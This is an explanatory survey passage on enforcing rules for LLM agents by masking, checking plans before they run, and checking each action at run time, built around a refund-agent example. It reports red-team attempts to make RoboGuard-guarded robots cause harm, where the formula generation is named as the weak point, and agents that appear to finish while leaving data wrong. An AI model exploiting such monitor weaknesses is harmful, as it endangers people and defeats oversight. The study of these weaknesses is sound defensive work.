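*SELP*, which Wu, Xiong and colleagues presented at the robotics conference ICRA in 2025, applies this idea to whole plans for two simulated robots. A drone has to visit rooms in a building of three or four storeys, and a robot arm has to move coloured blocks from racks into boxes. Each task comes with one to five rules in English. One such rule, not to visit the black room before the orange room, has nearly the same form as N1.

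The rules change with every task, so the system first translates them into formulas. A language model rewrites each command in 20 ways, and a fine-tuned translator produces 10 formulas for each version. A program then groups the 200 formulas by logical equivalence and selects the largest group, so formulas that look different but mean the same thing count as votes for one candidate. This voting raised translation accuracy from 88.4% to 98.0% for the drone and from 87.4% to 95.2% for the arm.

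Voting removes errors that occur in only a few translations, but not a misreading that most translations share. An ambiguous command can produce a large majority for the wrong formula. The refund shop needs voting less, since it writes its four norms once and can have a person check each formula.

SELP next combines the task and its rules into one automaton. These automata average 354 states and about 21,000 edges for the drone, and 338 states and about 26,000 edges for the arm. They are Büchi automata, which are designed for infinite traces, but Wu and colleagues use only formulas that a finite plan can satisfy.

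The planner then writes one action at a time. In their example, it has written "Goto" and assigns these probabilities to the next landmark:

| Next landmark | Before masking | After masking |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.75 | 0.00 |
| B | 0.19 | 0.76 |
| D | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| All others | 0.02 | 0.08 |

The sampler picks A, and the automaton moves to a state from which it can't reach acceptance. SELP sets the probability of A to zero, divides the remaining probabilities by 0.25 and samples again, this time picking B. The probabilities are the same as if SELP had tested every landmark first, but the automaton only has to check the actions the model proposes.

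Wu and colleagues tested SELP on 500 tasks in building and table layouts that were not in the training data. Their safety rate is the share of plans that satisfy the whole command, including the task, so it is close to the safe success rate. To measure what masking contributes, they ran SELP again without it, and also without fine-tuning the planner.

| System | Drone: safety rate | Drone: planning time | Arm: safety rate | Arm: planning time |
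|---|---|---|---|---|
| SELP | 95.2% | 6.4 s | 93.6% | 7.6 s |
| SELP without masking | 80.8% | 2.9 s | 69.6% | 3.5 s |
| SELP without fine-tuning | 77.8% | 10.1 s | 81.4% | 11.9 s |
| GPT-4, prompt only | 37.6% | 2.2 s | 30.8% | 4.1 s |

Masking added 14 percentage points for the drone and 24 for the arm, and roughly doubled the planning time. It also made the drone's safe plans 7.6% slower to carry out and the arm's slightly faster. Wu and colleagues attribute the drone's slowdown to the altered probabilities. The average covers only safe plans, so another possible cause is that the masked system produced safe plans for harder tasks on which the unmasked one failed.

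4.8% of the drone plans failed even though every one completed its visits. A correct formula and a perfect mask would have let no unsafe plan through. Wrong translations probably explain at least some of the failures, because a mask built from the wrong formula enforces the wrong rule.

The planner was the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, which reached only 5.2% and 3.0% without fine-tuning or masking. Masking has less to correct in a model that already follows most rules, so today's models would probably gain less from it. The comparison also included prompting GPT-4 and a brute-force search of the automaton. The search often hit its 300-second limit and had safety rates of 84.6% and 74.0%, so the language model helped find compliant plans quickly, even where an exact search was available.

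### Beam search with a deadline

SELP commits to each action before considering the next. Collura, Tit and colleagues (2025), in *TRIDENT*, use beam search instead, which keeps several partial texts, called beams, and extends the most probable ones in parallel. The method, later renamed ABS, takes an LTLf formula and works as follows:

1. It compiles the formula into an automaton and computes each state's distance from acceptance, in tokens. A dead state has infinite distance.
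2. At each step, it discards any token after which the distance would exceed the number of tokens left.
3. It raises the scores of tokens that bring the text closer to acceptance, and raises them more as the deadline approaches.
4. At the end, it ranks the surviving texts by the model's original probabilities and returns the best.

One example requires a text to contain the words "cat" and "politician" before it ends. "Cat" takes one token, "politician" three and the end marker one, so the initial distance, meaning the fewest tokens needed to finish, is five. With 20 tokens left, the model has room for other words. With five left and neither word written, only the two words and the end marker fit.

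The strength of the push in step 3 depends on the distance d and the number of tokens left, r:

```
α = α_min + (1 − α_min) · min(1, (d / r)^γ)
```

α is roughly how far the method raises a helpful token's score towards the highest score at that step. With α_min = 0.5 and γ = 1, α is 0.625 for a text at distance five with 20 tokens left, and 1 when five tokens are left.

Collura and colleagues prove that the result satisfies the formula whenever a compliant text fits within the length limit, mainly because a beam survives step 2 only if it still has room to finish. This also stops the refund plan from rambling until it has no room for the notification. After `issue_refund`, the distance is the number of tokens needed to write the notification and end the plan, and the method never lets the remaining space fall below it. The method does not guarantee finding the most probable compliant text,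 which is an NP-hard problem, meaning that no known algorithm solves it efficiently in every case.

When asked to write sentences using given words in a given order, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with this method complied in every case. Without it, GPT-4 complied in 83.3% of cases and the reasoning model o1 in 99.8%. The constrained sentences scored slightly better than those of the OpenAI models on two of four quality measures and slightly worse on the other two. The o1 result suggests that capable models rarely break simple ordering rules, so the mask has few violations to prevent. But for a shop that handles a million refunds, a failure rate of 0.2% would mean 2,000 failures.

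In a second experiment, the method labelled sequences of clothing images whose order followed known rules. With ten beams, the share of sequences labelled entirely correctly rose from 64.1% to 80.7%. The rules helped because they were true of the images and so ruled out wrong labels. Neither experiment involved an agent's plan, and norms for an agent do not automatically give the same benefit. A rule against PayPal refunds, for example, contains no information about what the customer needs.

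### How masking changes the model's choices

Suppose the refund agent has verified the customer and read the order. The customer paid by card but insists on a refund to PayPal. The checker enforces only N2. The model has a 0.9 probability of starting with `issue_refund`, but only 1% of its continuations from there name the card, the permitted payment method. It has a 0.1 probability of starting with `notify_customer` to explain that PayPal is not possible, and all of its continuations from there comply.

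| | `issue_refund` | `notify_customer` |
|---|---|---|
| Model's probability | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Share of continuations that comply | 0.01 | 1.00 |
| Product | 0.009 | 0.100 |
| Share among the model's compliant plans | 8% | 92% |
| Share with step-by-step masking | 90% | 10% |

If the shop let the model write many plans and kept only the compliant ones, 8% of those would start with a refund. With the mask, 90% do, because the mask allows `issue_refund` as long as any compliant continuation exists, however improbable. When the model then reaches the payment method, the mask blocks PayPal and the model writes the card instead. The agent refunds the money to a card that the customer asked it not to use. This plan complies with N2, but the model would have written it less than 1% of the time without the mask.

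Lowering the sampling temperature makes this worse, because the sampler then favours the most probable token more strongly. At temperature zero, the masked model always starts with the refund.

*Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) gives the exact correction. Let h(text) be the probability that the model, if it continued freely from this text, would end with a compliant one. The correct probability of the next token v is then:

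```
p(v | text, compliant) = p(v | text) · h(text + v) / h(text)
```

Masking checks only whether h is above zero. Computing h itself is difficult because it requires adding up the probabilities of all compliant continuations. *Grammar-Aligned Decoding* (2024), which introduced this problem under that name, describes an exact solution as intractable in general.

The effect occurs even when the model has no preferences. *The Parser Already Knows* (2026) adapts an example in which a model writes five digits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. The grammar accepts only `00000` and the 16 strings that start with 1, so each should have probability 1/17. With masking, the model starts with 0 half the time and must then continue with zeros, so `00000` gets probability 1/2 and each of the other strings gets 1/32.

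The size of the distortion depends on how much probability the mask removes. *AdapTrack* (2025) shows that masking changes the ratio between the probabilities of two compliant outputs by a factor that depends on the allowed probability at each step. In the refund case, the model gives the card refund 0.09 times the probability of the notification. The mask leaves only 0.01 of the probability at the payment method, so the ratio rises a hundredfold, to 9. If the model had complied 99% of the time at that step without the mask, the ratio would have changed by only about 1%. A checker can log the allowed probability at each step with little extra computation, and a very low value suggests that the mask is forcing a plan the model would hardly ever have written.

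Researchers have proposed several remedies:

- Rejection sampling lets the model write freely and discards whatever violates the constraint. The accepted outputs have exactly the right distribution, but they may be rare. In one example in *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025), only 2 of 500 outputs from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model complied.
- The algorithm in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding* starts as ordinary masking and improves its estimate of h as it draws more samples. This suits a program that samples repeatedly from one prompt better than an agent that meets a new customer each time.
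- *GrammarRL* (2026) trains the model with the mask switched on. The model receives a reward for each whole output, and a penalty keeps it from drifting too far from the original model. This requires a model that the developer can train, and rewards that reflect what a good plan is.

*Future Validity is the Missing Statistic* (2026) finds the same distortion in speculative decoding, which speeds up a model by drafting several tokens with little computation and having the model check them.

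Beam search can help in a simple case like the refund. The method of Collura and colleagues does not renormalise after masking, and it compares whole texts at the end. With two beams, it could keep both the card refund, at 0.009, and the notification, at 0.1, then return the notification. But with a longer plan, variants of the refund could fill every beam before the payment method comes up.

### Format constraints and reasoning

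A mask can also prevent the model from working through a problem before it answers. In *CRANE*, Banerjee, Suresh and colleagues (2025) try to explain why format constraints sometimes reduce accuracy, as Tam and colleagues had found. They consider the yes-or-no question of whether a path leads from one point in a network to another. If the grammar permits only "yes" or "no", the model has to answer in a single step, and a model with a fixed number of layers can do only a limited kind of computation in one step. They prove that no such model can solve this problem in one step for networks of every size, unless two classes of problems that most researchers believe to be different are in fact the same.

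The remedy is to let the model reason in free text before it writes a constrained answer. Banerjee and colleagues prove that a grammar allowing this restores the model's abilities. Their method, CRANE, switches between unconstrained reasoning and constrained results. It improved accuracy by up to 10 percentage points over both strict masking and no masking on tests of symbolic mathematics and logic.

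The refund agent can work the same way. Its norms concern calls, so the mask should apply only to calls. A model that writes "I could look at the order first" in its reasoning has not yet read the order. XGrammar-2 supports this approach because its grammar takes effect only when the model starts a call.

Omelchenko and Strukov (2025), in *Impact of decoding methods in LLMs on the correctness of agent action*, tested format constraints on agent plans. Ten open models planned one to seven actions in small simulated worlds, for example to find a key and open a door. Omelchenko and Strukov scored each plan by how many of its opening steps matched the correct plan. Depending on the world, a mask enforcing the plan's format left the score unchanged or improved it for seven to nine of the ten models. The 3-billion-parameter Llama improved most, by 151% in relative terms. The largest model, with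 30 billion parameters, did not improve, and another model's score fell by 1.4%.

Part of the improvement comes from a weak baseline. Some unconstrained models reasoned despite the instruction not to, and two of them failed completely in the hardest world because they reached the 4,096-token limit before finishing a plan. The mask made two other models 6 to 25 times faster by cutting this reasoning short. The tasks were also easy enough for the strongest models to solve almost perfectly with or without the mask. The experiment therefore fits Banerjee and colleagues' theory, which predicts harm only where a problem needs more computation than the permitted text allows. In one of the worlds, an 8-billion-parameter model trained to reason at length did much better when the format included a field for reasoning before the plan.

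### Plans written before any tool has run

When the model writes a whole plan at once, the mask has no tool results, so it cannot ensure that `verify_identity` will succeed. If verification fails and the agent continues with the plan, the next call breaks N1. SELP mostly avoids this problem because its automaton treats every planned visit as successful. That is more reasonable for a drone's visits in a simulated building than for identity checks on customers who may be impostors.

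The shop can get around this in two ways. It can require the plan to branch, with a grammar that permits `read_order` only in the branch where verification has succeeded. Or it can constrain one call at a time, so that the agent runs each call and the result updates the norm's automaton before the model writes the next call. If verification fails, N1 stays in "not verified" and the mask keeps blocking `read_order`.

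With the second option, the mask uses the same trace as runtime enforcement but handles forbidden calls differently. A runtime check refuses the finished call and can return a reason to the agent, whereas a mask leads the model to a different call without explanation. In the PayPal case, a refusal might prompt the model to write to the customer, while the mask makes it fill in the card.

### Models that run on someone else's servers

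A mask has to act after the model computes its probabilities and before the sampler picks a token, so it must run inside the program that runs the model. A shop with its own copy of an open-weight model can do this with SGLang or vLLM, two open-source programs for serving models that include XGrammar-2. With a hosted model, the provider does the sampling, so the shop can use only the constraints that the provider's interface accepts. Many providers return only the text or the probabilities of the few most likely tokens, and even a full list of probabilities would arrive too late if the provider had already picked the token.

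The shop can enforce some norms with very little support from the provider. It sends the list of tools with each request, so it can leave out `read_order` until verification has succeeded. If the model writes the call anyway, the shop's program refuses to run it. If the interface enforces a schema for arguments, the shop can apply N2 by listing the permitted payment identifiers as the only allowed values. N3 is harder because leaving out `close_case` after a refund doesn't keep the model from ending its turn. For that, the shop needs an option that forces another tool call. Before relying on any of these methods, the shop should find out whether the provider masks tokens or only instructs the model to follow the schema.

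SELP's masking and the beam search of Collura and colleagues need access to the probabilities, so neither works through an interface that accepts only schemas. Rejection sampling still works there because it needs only finished plans and a program to check them. The number of plans the shop must generate depends on how often the model complies unaided. If 90% of its plans obey the norms, the shop needs about 1.1 plans per case on average, but if only 2 in 500 do, it needs 250.

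## Checking the finished plan before anything runs

An agent that writes its whole plan in advance can submit it to a checker before making the first call. The check usually runs as a loop:

1. A program converts the plan into a formal object. This is either a list of calls or a graph that shows which step follows each possible result.
2. The checker compares the list or graph with every norm.
3. If the plan can break a norm, the checker returns a counterexample, which is a sequence of calls and results that follows the plan and ends in a breach.
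4. The model revises the plan, and the loop starts again.

If no plan passes within a set number of attempts, the agent needs a fallback, such as handing the case to a person. The amount of work in step 2 depends on whether the plan has branches.

### Straight lists

Suppose the refund agent plans to verify the customer, read the order, refund the card and close the case, and that every call succeeds. The checker runs N3's automaton over the four calls, and the automaton ends in "violated" because the agent closes the case before sending the required notification. The checker does one lookup per call, so checking time is proportional to the number of calls.

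*SAGE* (Bui, Moon and colleagues, 2026) describes a checker of this kind for simulated household robots. About 250 lines of Python keep track of five facts, such as what the robot is holding and which containers are open. For each planned action, the program checks that the action's conditions are met, then updates the facts as if the action had succeeded. For example, a robot may pick up an object only if it has found one and its hand is empty. Checking a plan takes 0.008 milliseconds and no language model calls. The checker stops at the first fault and returns a reason from a fixed list, such as "no find before pick". The model then rewrites only the part of the plan that serves the failed sub-goal, which takes fewer model calls than replanning the whole task.

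Adding the checker to a planner without one raised the share of steps the simulator accepted by up to 11 percentage points. The simulator accepts or rejects steps independently of the checker's rules, so this increase suggests that the rules describe the simulator's behaviour well. But blocking a bad step can raise this share without bringing the robot closer to its goal.

A program can repair some faults without a language model. *GAVEL* (2026) describes a planner that applies each action to a graph of the robot's surroundings. If a grasp would fail because the robot is too far away, the planner inserts a step that moves the robot closer. Only faults without such a fix go back to the language model. In the refund case, a program could insert a missing `verify_identity` call in the same way, but it could not repair a refund to PayPal, because the right replacement depends on what the customer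 wants.

A plan that is a list of calls has only one possible run if each call has only one possible result. A checker that also allows for a failed verification has to consider more than one run, even though the plan still looks like a list.

### Plans with branches

This plan says what to do when a call fails:

```
1  verify_identity      success → 2      failure → 5
2  read_order           → 3
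3  issue_refund (card)  confirmed → 4    error → 5
4  notify_customer      → 5
5  close_case           → end
```

The plan has only three possible runs, so a checker could test them one by one. But 20 two-way branches in a row allow more than a million runs, and a loop allows infinitely many. Model checking avoids testing each run separately by exploring pairs of a place in the plan and a state of the norm's automaton. Two runs that reach the same pair can continue in the same ways, so the checker needs to examine each pair only once. The set of all pairs is called the product.

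For N3, the plan has six places, counting the end, and the automaton has three states, which makes 18 pairs. Only eight are reachable:

| Place in the plan and N3 state | Call | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| 1, nothing owed | `verify_identity` | success: 2, nothing owed; failure: 5, nothing owed |
| 2, nothing owed | `read_order` | 3, nothing owed |
| 3, nothing owed | `issue_refund` | confirmed: 4, notification owed; error: 5, notification owed |
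| 4, notification owed | `notify_customer` | 5, nothing owed |
| 5, nothing owed | `close_case` | end, nothing owed |
| 5, notification owed | `close_case` | end, violated |

Step 5 appears twice because closing the case is fine on some routes and a breach on another. The counterexample is verify (success), read, refund (error), close. In N3, `refund` means the call, whether or not the payment goes through, so the agent owes the customer a message even after an error. The model can fix the plan by sending the error to step 4. The message then has to say that the refund failed, but N3 does not cover what the message says.

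Suppose the plan returns to step 1 whenever verification fails. It now has infinitely many runs, but the checker still finishes because the new edge leads from "1, nothing owed" back to itself and adds no pairs. The agent could still run forever if a caller kept failing verification, so the plan should limit the number of attempts.

The checker can also test the norms one at a time, because a plan complies only if every run satisfies every norm. Testing N1, N3 and N4 separately involves at most 60 pairs, compared with 216 for a single automaton that combines all three.

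*Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) uses products to check workflow graphs, in which developers set the order of an agent's steps. Its program extracts the graph from code written for any of four common agent frameworks, so nobody has to model it by hand. The program also looks for structural defects, such as a step with no way forward or a loop with no exit.

They tested it on 18 workflows of 5 to 12 steps, which they wrote themselves and seeded with defects. Five had structural defects. Ten had no step for human approval, although some were low-risk and may not need one. The product check also found a workflow that drafted an email without a review afterward, which ten random runs of that workflow had not caught. That is only one extra violation, but random runs miss little in workflows this small. Structural checks on an artificial graph with 5,000 nodes took about 105 milliseconds.

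In their rule language, `a -> F b` requires only that b happen before a happens again, though it is easy to misread as "after a, b eventually happens". If a norm like N3 is written in this form, a plan that issues one refund and never notifies the customer satisfies the rule. To decide N3, the checker also has to reject any run that ends in "notification owed".

The product check treats every branch in the graph as possible, which can cause false alarms. Suppose a plan stores the result of verification at step 1 and tests the stored value at step 4. The checker also explores a route where verification fails at step 1 but the test at step 4 finds a success. Xavier and colleagues did not measure how often this happens.

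### Plans that depend on data

A checker can rule out such impossible routes by tracking what the agent must know at each step. *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) gives every tool a contract that lists what must be true before a call and what will be true of its result. A program combines the contracts with the conditions on the plan's branches and passes the resulting formulas to Dafny, an automated program verifier. Dafny tries to prove that every call meets its contract, that the plan never gets stuck and that every run obeys the policy.

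In their example, an airline agent plans a cancellation. The plan is to look up the reservation, compute the hours since booking, then cancel if the result is 24 or less and decline otherwise. The plan can't get stuck at this branch because the two conditions cover every number. But the policy also requires the agent to check that the passenger has not already flown part of the trip. The plan omits this check, so the verifier rejects it before the agent calls any tool.

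The policy rules can also specify where a value must come from. One airline rule requires the refund amount to come from a reservation lookup, which excludes an amount the model made up. To check such a rule, the verifier records which calls contributed to each value. The refund shop could likewise require the refund amount to come from `read_order`.

He and colleagues tested the system with four models on 207 tasks from three benchmarks. The system broke none of the specified rules, while the others complied in at most 93% of cases. Its task success rate was 4.7 to 43.9 percentage points higher than the best competitor's, depending on the model and benchmark. The system checks each call again at run time, because the verifier may fail to prove some rules and the agent may depart from its plan, so we can't credit the perfect compliance to plan checking alone. The higher success rate is better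 evidence of the plan's value, since the plan gives the agent steps to follow and to return to when the runtime check blocks a call.

### What a complete plan makes possible

A runtime check on an `issue_refund` call can't determine whether the agent will notify the customer afterwards. A plan checker can examine the later steps. If any possible run of the plan would leave a required notification unsent, the checker rejects the plan before any money leaves the shop's account. The rejection delays the task, but the shop has no payment to reverse or message to retract.

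A mask can enforce N3 on a plan too, but it cannot change what the model has already written, which is why the masked model refunded the card in the PayPal case. A plan checker can report to the model that step 3 breaks N2, and the model can replace the whole refund with a message to the customer.

This ensures only that the plan complies with N3. An agent with an approved plan can still issue the refund and stop. The shop can reduce this risk by having an ordinary program carry out the approved plan, filling in values such as the payment method as results arrive. A similar strict mode from He and colleagues permits only the steps in the plan.

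### When a language model translates the plan or the rules

The refund agent's plan already consists of tool calls, and a person has checked its four formulas. Systems for the general public often start from plain English, so a language model has to translate the plan, the rules or both. The model checker is exact, but its result depends on the translation. Dantas and colleagues cite a test in which GPT-4o translated planning problems into a formal language: 96.1% of its translations were well formed, but only 24.8% had the correct meaning.

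Newer models are better at translating plans into formal language. In *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods*, Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues (2025) asked models to translate a plan in English into input for the model checker NuSMV, along with a formula for the goal. NuSMV then tested whether the plan was valid.

| Model and method | F1 score | Unusable output |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, with model checking | 96.3% | 6.9% |
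| GPT-5, judging the plan directly | 99.7% | 0% |
| GPT-4o, with model checking | 51.5% | 34.6% |
| GPT-4o, judging the plan directly | 80.0% | 0% |

The F1 score combines the share of approved plans that are valid with the share of valid plans that the method approves. Ramani and colleagues excluded unusable outputs from the scores. Counting them as errors would lower GPT-5's accuracy with model checking from 95.9% to about 89%.

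Both models did better without the model checker, which suggests that the translation introduced more errors than the exact check removed. Ramani and colleagues did not systematically test whether the generated formal models meant the same as the plans, and they report that some passed verification without fully reflecting the plan's intent. An agent that writes its plan as tool calls avoids this translation, because an ordinary program can convert the calls.

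The rules can go wrong too. *VeriPlan* (Lee, Porfirio and colleagues, 2025) presents a planner for everyday tasks such as scheduling a week's appointments. GPT-4 writes the plan, turns the user's rules into formulas and translates the formulas back into English for the user to confirm. GPT-4 also translates the plan for PRISM, another model checker, which reports any broken rules. GPT-4 gets three attempts, after which the user can adjust the rules.

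Twelve people tried the full system and three reduced versions. They rated the full system significantly higher than GPT-4 alone on output quality, usefulness and satisfaction, but not on ease of use. These ratings do not measure how many plans obeyed the rules. With the version that did not let users correct the translated rules, five of the twelve gave up after at most two attempts because the translations were wrong.

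Even a confirmed rule can be wrong. One of the templates in *VeriPlan* expresses "do not brown the meatballs until you have mixed the ingredients" as `G(¬brown U mix)`. The `G` applies the condition afresh at every step, so the cook may brown the meatballs only while also mixing the ingredients. A sensible plan that mixes first and browns later therefore fails. N1 has nearly the same meaning but avoids this problem because it has no `G`. A user who sees only the English version could not spot the mistake.

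When a model writes both the plan and the formula, a failed check does not show which of them is wrong. *As You Wish* (Zuzuárregui and Carpin, 2026) addresses this problem for farm robot missions, such as "measure the temperature, and if it is low, take a CO2 reading". One instance of Claude writes the plan and another writes the formula. A program generates sample runs that satisfy the formula, and GPT-5 judges whether they match the request. If they don't, the system attributes the error to the formula. If they do, the model checker SPIN explores every run of the plan, and the system attributes any violation to the plan.

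The system succeeded in 63 of 70 attempts on 14 missions of 6 to 19 tasks. Wording mattered more than length: one 15-task mission succeeded in all five attempts when its conditions were explicit but in only two when they were vague, while a 19-task mission always succeeded. The formulas also covered only what the request mentioned. For example, one farmer asked for 300 feet of seeds in a row, but the field measured about 285 by 275 feet. When a check fails, the refund shop can normally assume that the plan is at fault, because a person has checked its formulas.

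In some systems, a language model gives the verdict as well. *VerifyLLM* (Grigorev, Kovalev and Panov, 2025) translates a household task into a formula but does not run an automaton over the plan. Using the terms of the formula as a guide, a language model looks at each action and a few of its neighbours and decides whether to keep, move or remove the action or add a missing one before it. Removing the formula lowered the corrected plans' similarity to reference plans only from 0.183 to 0.178, on a scale where 1 means identical, while removing the language model's verification lowered it to 0.072. The method is a language model's review with some help from logic, and it does not guarantee soundness. It can also miss a breach of N3 if the refund and `close_case` are too far apart in the plan.

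### Rules that depend on the surroundings

Some rules are too general to check until someone works out what they require in a particular place. *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) describes RoboGuard, a system in which GPT-4o receives rules such as "do not physically harm anyone" and a map of the robot's surroundings. If the map shows a person, GPT-4o writes a formula that forbids the robot to drive to that person. GPT-4o does not receive the user's request, which makes it harder for a malicious user to influence the formulas.

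An automaton built from the formulas then checks the robot's plan. The robot carries out the plan if it passes. Otherwise, RoboGuard uses control synthesis, which constructs safe behaviour from a formula. Ravichandran and colleagues describe the result as following the user's wishes as far as safety permits, but the algorithm they print discards a failing plan and returns the safety formula in its place. A formula made up of prohibitions doesn't require the robot to do its task, so a robot that stands still could satisfy it. Similarly, a refund agent that closes every case without doing anything else satisfies all four norms.

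Ravichandran and colleagues tested RoboGuard against users trying to make the robot cause harm. With RoboGuard, the share of attempts that ended in the robot carrying out an unsafe plan fell from 92% to below 2.5%, and the robot still completed every safe task in the test. Attackers who could see RoboGuard's internal state succeeded in 5.2% of attempts. The formulas seem to be the weak point. When GPT-4o wrote them without reasoning step by step, the attackers' success rate in one set of environments rose from 4.3% to 12.8%.

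The formulas can cover only what is on the map. In a trial, the user asked a real robot to find a person and collide with them. The map showed nobody at first, so RoboGuard had no relevant rule and approved a plan to explore. Once the robot detected someone, RoboGuard generated the missing rule and blocked the next plan.

### Where the verdict stops

The checker's verdict holds only for the actions and results in its model. The refund plan above allows two results for `issue_refund`, "confirmed" and "error". A real payment service may also time out, leaving it unclear whether the payment went through. The graph has no edge for this, so the verdict does not cover what the agent does next, and if the agent tries again, it may pay twice. He et al. handle such gaps by comparing every result with the tool's contract and aborting if the result violates it, because the proof about the plan then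 no longer applies. The verdict also does not cover changes in the world after the check.

A more basic obstacle, according to Dantas and colleagues, is that static checks need a finite graph in advance, while most deployed agents plan as results come in. VeriGuard, a system from Google, avoids this problem by verifying a reusable policy instead of each plan. A developer can also fix the workflow graph in advance and let the model make choices only within its steps, but this helps only if the steps are narrow enough. If one step lets the model call any tool in any sequence, the graph permits reading an order before verification, and the checker has to reject the graph.

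The shop could instead have the agent plan in stages. The first plan covers verification and reading the order, and the second covers the refund and everything after it. When the agent writes the second plan, it already knows that verification succeeded and how the customer paid. To check the second plan, the checker has to start each automaton in the state it reached at the end of the first stage, so that any duties still owed carry over.

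Size is the least tested of these limits. According to Dantas and colleagues, existing verified systems handle plans of 5 to 30 actions, and none of the studies they reviewed shows model checking on realistic tasks with hundreds of actions. The difficulty comes from the number of facts the checker has to track. Each independent yes-or-no fact can double the number of possible situations, so 20 facts can produce about a million situations for every step of the plan. Length alone should not be an obstacle, since checking a straight list takes time proportional to its length.

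He and colleagues limit this growth by splitting plans into reusable sub-plans, such as one for cancelling and one for refunding. They verify each sub-plan once and then treat it as a single tool with its own contract. This approach is untested on plans of hundreds of actions, but a refund plan with five or six calls is well within the tested range.

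## Checking each action as the agent takes it

A runtime checker tests calls one at a time, so it also works for agents that never write a complete plan. The program that runs the agent's tools passes every proposed call to the checker, which then works through five steps:

1. It holds the call, so that nothing happens yet.
2. It looks up the facts that the norms depend on, such as how the customer paid.
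3. It works out which state each norm's automaton would enter if the call ran, and tests any conditions on the data.
4. It allows the call, refuses it, replaces it, asks a person or stops the agent.
5. If the call runs, it adds the call and its result to the trace and advances the automata.

Suppose a customer paid for order 4821 by credit card and wants the refund sent to PayPal. The agent wrongly begins by trying to read the order immediately.

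| Proposed call | What the checker finds | Response |
|---|---|---|
| `read_order`, order 4821 | N1's automaton is in "not verified" | Refuse; the agent must verify the customer first |
| `verify_identity` | No norm restricts this call | Allow; the call succeeds and N1's automaton moves to "verified" |
| `read_order`, order 4821 | The verified customer owns the order | Allow |
| `issue_refund` to PayPal | The customer paid by credit card | Refuse under N2 |
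| `issue_refund` to gift card 77 | The gift card exists and belongs to the customer | Allow |

The checker can decide N1 mostly from the trace, but N2 requires a lookup in the order database. A plan or a grammar can contain only an earlier copy of that data, which may be out of date. The runtime checker reads the current record just before any money moves. This check matters because the refund tool may not catch a violation. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) describes tools that execute any well-formed call, even one the policy forbids, so the agent appears to finish the task while leaving the database in a wrong state.

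During the lookup, the checker might also read an order that the agent is not yet allowed to read, and a refusal such as "this order was paid by credit card" would reveal the payment method to the agent. The checker should therefore test N1 first and keep order data out of any refusal it issues before verification.

### Refusing an action and giving the reason

In *Plug in the Safety Chip* (2024), Yang, Raman and colleagues put a monitor of this kind around household robots controlled by GPT-4. The monitor combines all the rules into one automaton and refuses any action that would leave the automaton unable to reach an accepting state. The robot may finish only when the automaton is in an accepting state, so it can't declare the task done before it has satisfied a rule like "close the fridge if you have ever opened it", which has the same form as N3.

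A refusal alone leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, so the model is likely to propose the same action again. The monitor therefore adds an explanation to the prompt. A language model writes the explanation, but only the automaton decides whether to refuse an action.

Yang and colleagues tested the monitor on simulated household tasks with one to five rules each. One set of rules concerned only the order in which the robot visits rooms, and the other also covered objects and appliances.

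| System | Room rules: safe | Room rules: successful | Household rules: safe | Household rules: successful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules in the prompt, worded by experts | 54% | 100% | 62% | 96% |
| Monitor, formulas not checked by experts | 84% | 76% | 94% | 88% |
| Monitor, formulas checked by experts | 100% | 98% | 100% | 98% |

The unchecked formulas reduced both safety and success, since a mistranslated rule can permit a forbidden action or block a harmless one. In tests on a real robot with more than five rules, the agent that had the rules only in its prompt never completed a run safely, while the monitored robot always did. That agent used a 2023 version of GPT-4, so its failures are weak evidence of how well current models follow rules in a prompt.

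### Rules with a choice of response

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, give developers a small language for runtime rules. Each rule has a trigger, some conditions and a response. N2 might look like this:

```
rule @refund_destination
trigger
    issue_refund
check
    !to_original_method
    !to_existing_gift_card
enforce
    llm_self_examine
end
```

The exclamation mark means "not", and the rule takes effect only if every condition holds. The developer writes each condition as a short Python function, which can examine the user's request and everything the agent has done so far. There are four responses:

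- `stop` ends the run.
- `user_inspection` asks the user whether to go ahead.
- `invoke_action` carries out a fixed action.
- `llm_self_examine` tells the model which rule it was about to break and lets it choose another action.

The shop has to match the response to the norm. Stopping the agent is safe when it tries to read an order too early. But if the agent still owes a notification, stopping it breaks N3, so the checker should send the notification first. Asking the user makes sense for a personal assistant, but in the refund case the user is the customer who wants PayPal, so the checker should ask an employee instead. Replacing PayPal with the credit card has the same drawback as a mask, because the customer asked the shop not to use that card.

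A rule can also respond when the agent finishes, which helps with N3 when an agent issues a refund and then stops. A rule with the trigger `agent_finish` and a condition such as `notification_owed` can then call `notify_customer`. The rule does not help if the program running the agent crashes.

Wang and colleagues tested the language in three settings. In the first, they gave a programming agent 750 risky instructions, and it proposed 422 programs. In two categories, 58 of these programs did not contain the requested flaw. The rules flagged 333 of the other 364, and most of the programs they missed concerned side channels, which leak information indirectly. Reviewers let 58 of the 333 flagged programs run because they were harmless, whereas an automatic `stop` would have blocked them.

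An unmonitored household robot carried out up to 79% of hazardous instructions, depending on the category. With the rules, it carried out none, and its success on safe tasks fell only from 58.6% to 54.3%. One rule, which lets the robot pour liquid only onto objects listed as suitable, prevented 96 of the hazards. The rules also prevented the violations in all eight driving scenarios, though the driving system was not a language model.

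Evaluating a rule's conditions took 2.8 milliseconds for programs and 1.1 milliseconds for household actions, compared with average run times of 25 and 10 seconds. Responding when a rule's conditions are met can take much longer, particularly if the checker has to wait for a person or another answer from the model.

The rules themselves are harder to get right. When OpenAI's o1 wrote the household rules, they missed about three in ten unsafe cases, and one banned all pouring, including watering plants. *AutoSpec* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) revises existing rules using traces that people have labelled safe or unsafe. For example, if a rule against deleting files keeps blocking the removal of temporary files, the program can add an exception. It tests candidate changes on the labelled traces and keeps the best. On 291 traces, this removed up to 94% of the false alarms while still catching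 most unsafe behaviour. A shop could use its employees' decisions on escalated refunds in the same way, but should have a person approve each change. Otherwise, if an employee often approved PayPal refunds too readily, the program would learn to weaken N2.

### Solvers and unknown facts

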